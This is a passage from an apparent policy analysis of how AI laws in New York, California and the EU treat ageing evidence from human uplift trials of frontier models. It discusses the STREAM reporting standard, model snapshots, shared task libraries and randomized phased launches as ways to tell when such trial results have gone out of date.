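New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act has the same trigger for a new report as California's law, and legislators also copied California's requirements for safety frameworks. The developer in the invented case would therefore probably get the same answer in both states. If it had launched the agent mode in December 2026, the New York law wouldn't yet have applied.

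New York could change its reporting requirements without a new law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it could require a report whenever a developer gives a model the ability to run code or act without supervision. California's law gives its regulator no similar general power.

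Before the amendments, the New York law would have required large developers to pay for an independent compliance audit every year and banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley. Under that ban, the state could have challenged the agent launch without first showing that the developer had modified the model. The amended law is meant to create more transparency, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

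### Government trials and risk limits

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets an expiry date for trial results. Both leave developers to judge whether their evidence is still good enough, so government evaluators could help by running their own trials and stating what the results cover.

RAND ran a cyberattack trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. The results looked out of date within a month of publication, once RAND had tried an agent on the same challenges. A government institute could ask for such a retest just before each trial is published and release both results together. Readers would then know from the start whether software on sale could already do what the participants couldn't.

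Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, ran the biology pilot with deep research, but the pilot was too small to support a safety claim. Paskov and colleagues note that governments increasingly discuss human uplift studies, and cite documents from the UK institute and the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only one of the 16 practitioners they interviewed worked for a government institution.

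Secrecy makes old results harder to judge. Of the 16 studies those practitioners discussed in mid-2025, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers didn't expect to publish the other three, because of security or commercial concerns. Officials may therefore rely on trials whose date, tools and participants are known to few other people. The practitioners suggested giving different readers different levels of detail. A government could then keep the dangerous parts secret but still disclose, for example, that participants had no browser.

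NTI reports that researchers have produced many evaluation results without anyone first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. The choice of limit strongly affects how much uplift new tools could add before the Active Site trial result stops being valid. If the limit on uplift is 5, adding a modest browser might not require a new trial, but if the limit is 3, it probably would.

The laws discussed here don't settle how long an uplift trial's results stay valid. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of people harmed or the cost of the damage, which doesn't translate directly into an uplift ratio. The EU Code requires each company to set its own measurable risk levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. Two companies could therefore cite the same old trial for similar products and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need a new one.

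The Code requires companies to include a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for how accurate similar past assessments were. This is a sensible way to handle ageing evidence, but it works only if the company has some idea of how much new tools add. Trials with people haven't isolated that effect, so any margin for an agent mode would currently be largely guesswork.

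### The STREAM reporting standard

Outside researchers have proposed ways to make old results easier to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix.

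Under the standard, a developer states the exact model version it tested, the safeguards that were active and the techniques it used to get the best performance. These details would help answer open questions, such as which version of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic tested with people and whether Active Site's participants could use agent modes. The standard also calls for results under alternative test conditions. If developers routinely reported results with and without tools, readers could see how much the tools changed performance, at least for models working alone.

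STREAM mostly helps readers see when a test result is out of date, but it doesn't keep the result valid for longer. A developer could write a perfect report on a 2024 test of GPT-4 without browsing, and readers would still learn little from it about an agent in 2026. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests or the conclusions.

However, two of its items could help people detect ageing. Developers state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and they predict how well models will do in the near future. In the invented case, the developer might write in January that it would withdraw its claim if any version of the model completed the planning part of the task by itself. Once the agent mode was ready, anyone with access could run that test. If the developer predicted a score of 50% by summer and the agent scored 80%, readers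 would know that the developer's view of the risk was out of date.

In spring 2026, NTI reported that the Active Site result suggested that tacit knowledge was still a significant barrier to laboratory work "as of mid-2025". Readers could see from the date that they should be careful about applying the claim to newer models, but not that its explanation might be wrong. The reanalysis that November cast doubt on that explanation even for the models of 2025.

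STREAM began as a proposal. People at AI companies were consulted on it, but that doesn't commit those companies to using it. The EU Code already requires some of the same information in Model Reports, including how the company ran each evaluation and how results differ between versions of the model. But those reports go to the AI Office, whereas STREAM is meant to let outside readers judge a developer's claims.

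### Snapshots, shared tasks and phased launches

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested changes to the trials. One is for AI companies to guarantee access to a fixed snapshot of a model for the length of a study, labelled with its version and settings. This slows how quickly results go out of date during the trial but not afterwards, and researchers may even end up testing a product that customers can no longer buy.

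If the company keeps its product snapshots after the study, researchers could later give one group the January chat-only version and another the June agent in a single new trial, to measure how much the result has changed. Each snapshot has to include the whole configuration. If the company freezes the model but updates its search tool or filters during a trial, participants in the first and last weeks will be using different products.

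Anthropic already runs trials in which people use saved snapshots of its own models, but outside researchers need a company's cooperation to do the same. The EU Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It doesn't require companies to keep either version unchanged while a study runs.

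Shared task libraries would help researchers detect when trial results have gone out of date, because different teams could compare old and new products on the same tasks. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet and 15% with a chatbot, and two years later 12% complete it with the internet and 30% with an agent. The uplift ratio has risen from 1.5 to 2.5. An easier task can't explain the rise, because the task is the same, but differences between the participants might.

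Using a different task could easily hide the change. If 40% of people can do the second task with only the internet, the ratio can't exceed 2.5 even if everyone with the agent succeeds. If the agent raised success to 60%, the ratio would be 1.5, the same as the old chatbot's, and the developer might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

Tasks also go out of date when agents become able to complete them all or published solutions end up in a model's training data. The library would need new tasks regularly, while keeping some old ones so that researchers can link old and new results. Practitioners also suggested measuring each step of a task and asking experts, before a trial starts, what the trial's possible results would mean for the real world. Recording their answers would make it harder for a developer to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

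Sharing tasks could spread the cost across many organisations, but someone has to coordinate the sharing. The EU Code mentions the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure but doesn't require companies to share them. In March 2026, Paskov, Wei and colleagues listed task libraries and versioned access to models among "emerging solutions" in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. In May, they described the practitioners' proposals as early attempts, each with drawbacks.

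Companies often give a new feature to some users before others, and the last proposal is for researchers to compare the two groups while only one has it. In the invented case, the developer could give the agent mode to a random half of its users on June 14 and to the rest four weeks later. During those four weeks, researchers would recruit volunteers from both halves and set them the same harmless biology task. Both groups would have the chat-only product, so the difference in their results would show what the agent mode added.

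Comparing the half of users who have the new agent with the half who don't would show that earlier trial results were out of date almost as soon as it happened. A large AI company could probably recruit the few hundred volunteers needed from each half in four weeks, but the task would have to be short, which rules out eight weeks of laboratory work. Half of the company's users would also already have the agent by the time the results were ready. Starting with a much smaller share of users would reduce that risk.

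The order of the launch also has to be unrelated to users' abilities. OpenAI has often given its strongest new features first to people on expensive plans, who may be more skilled with AI or more willing to spend time on a task. Comparing them with free users would not separate the tool's effect from these differences. Choosing at random who gets a feature first would solve this with little extra effort, since the company has to launch the feature in stages anyway.

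One of the practitioners called phased launches an underused opportunity. The EU Code gives, as an example of a safety measure, expanding access gradually and basing each expansion on what the company learns from monitoring. A company that already launches features this way would only have to choose the first users at random and let researchers give them a task to run a trial.
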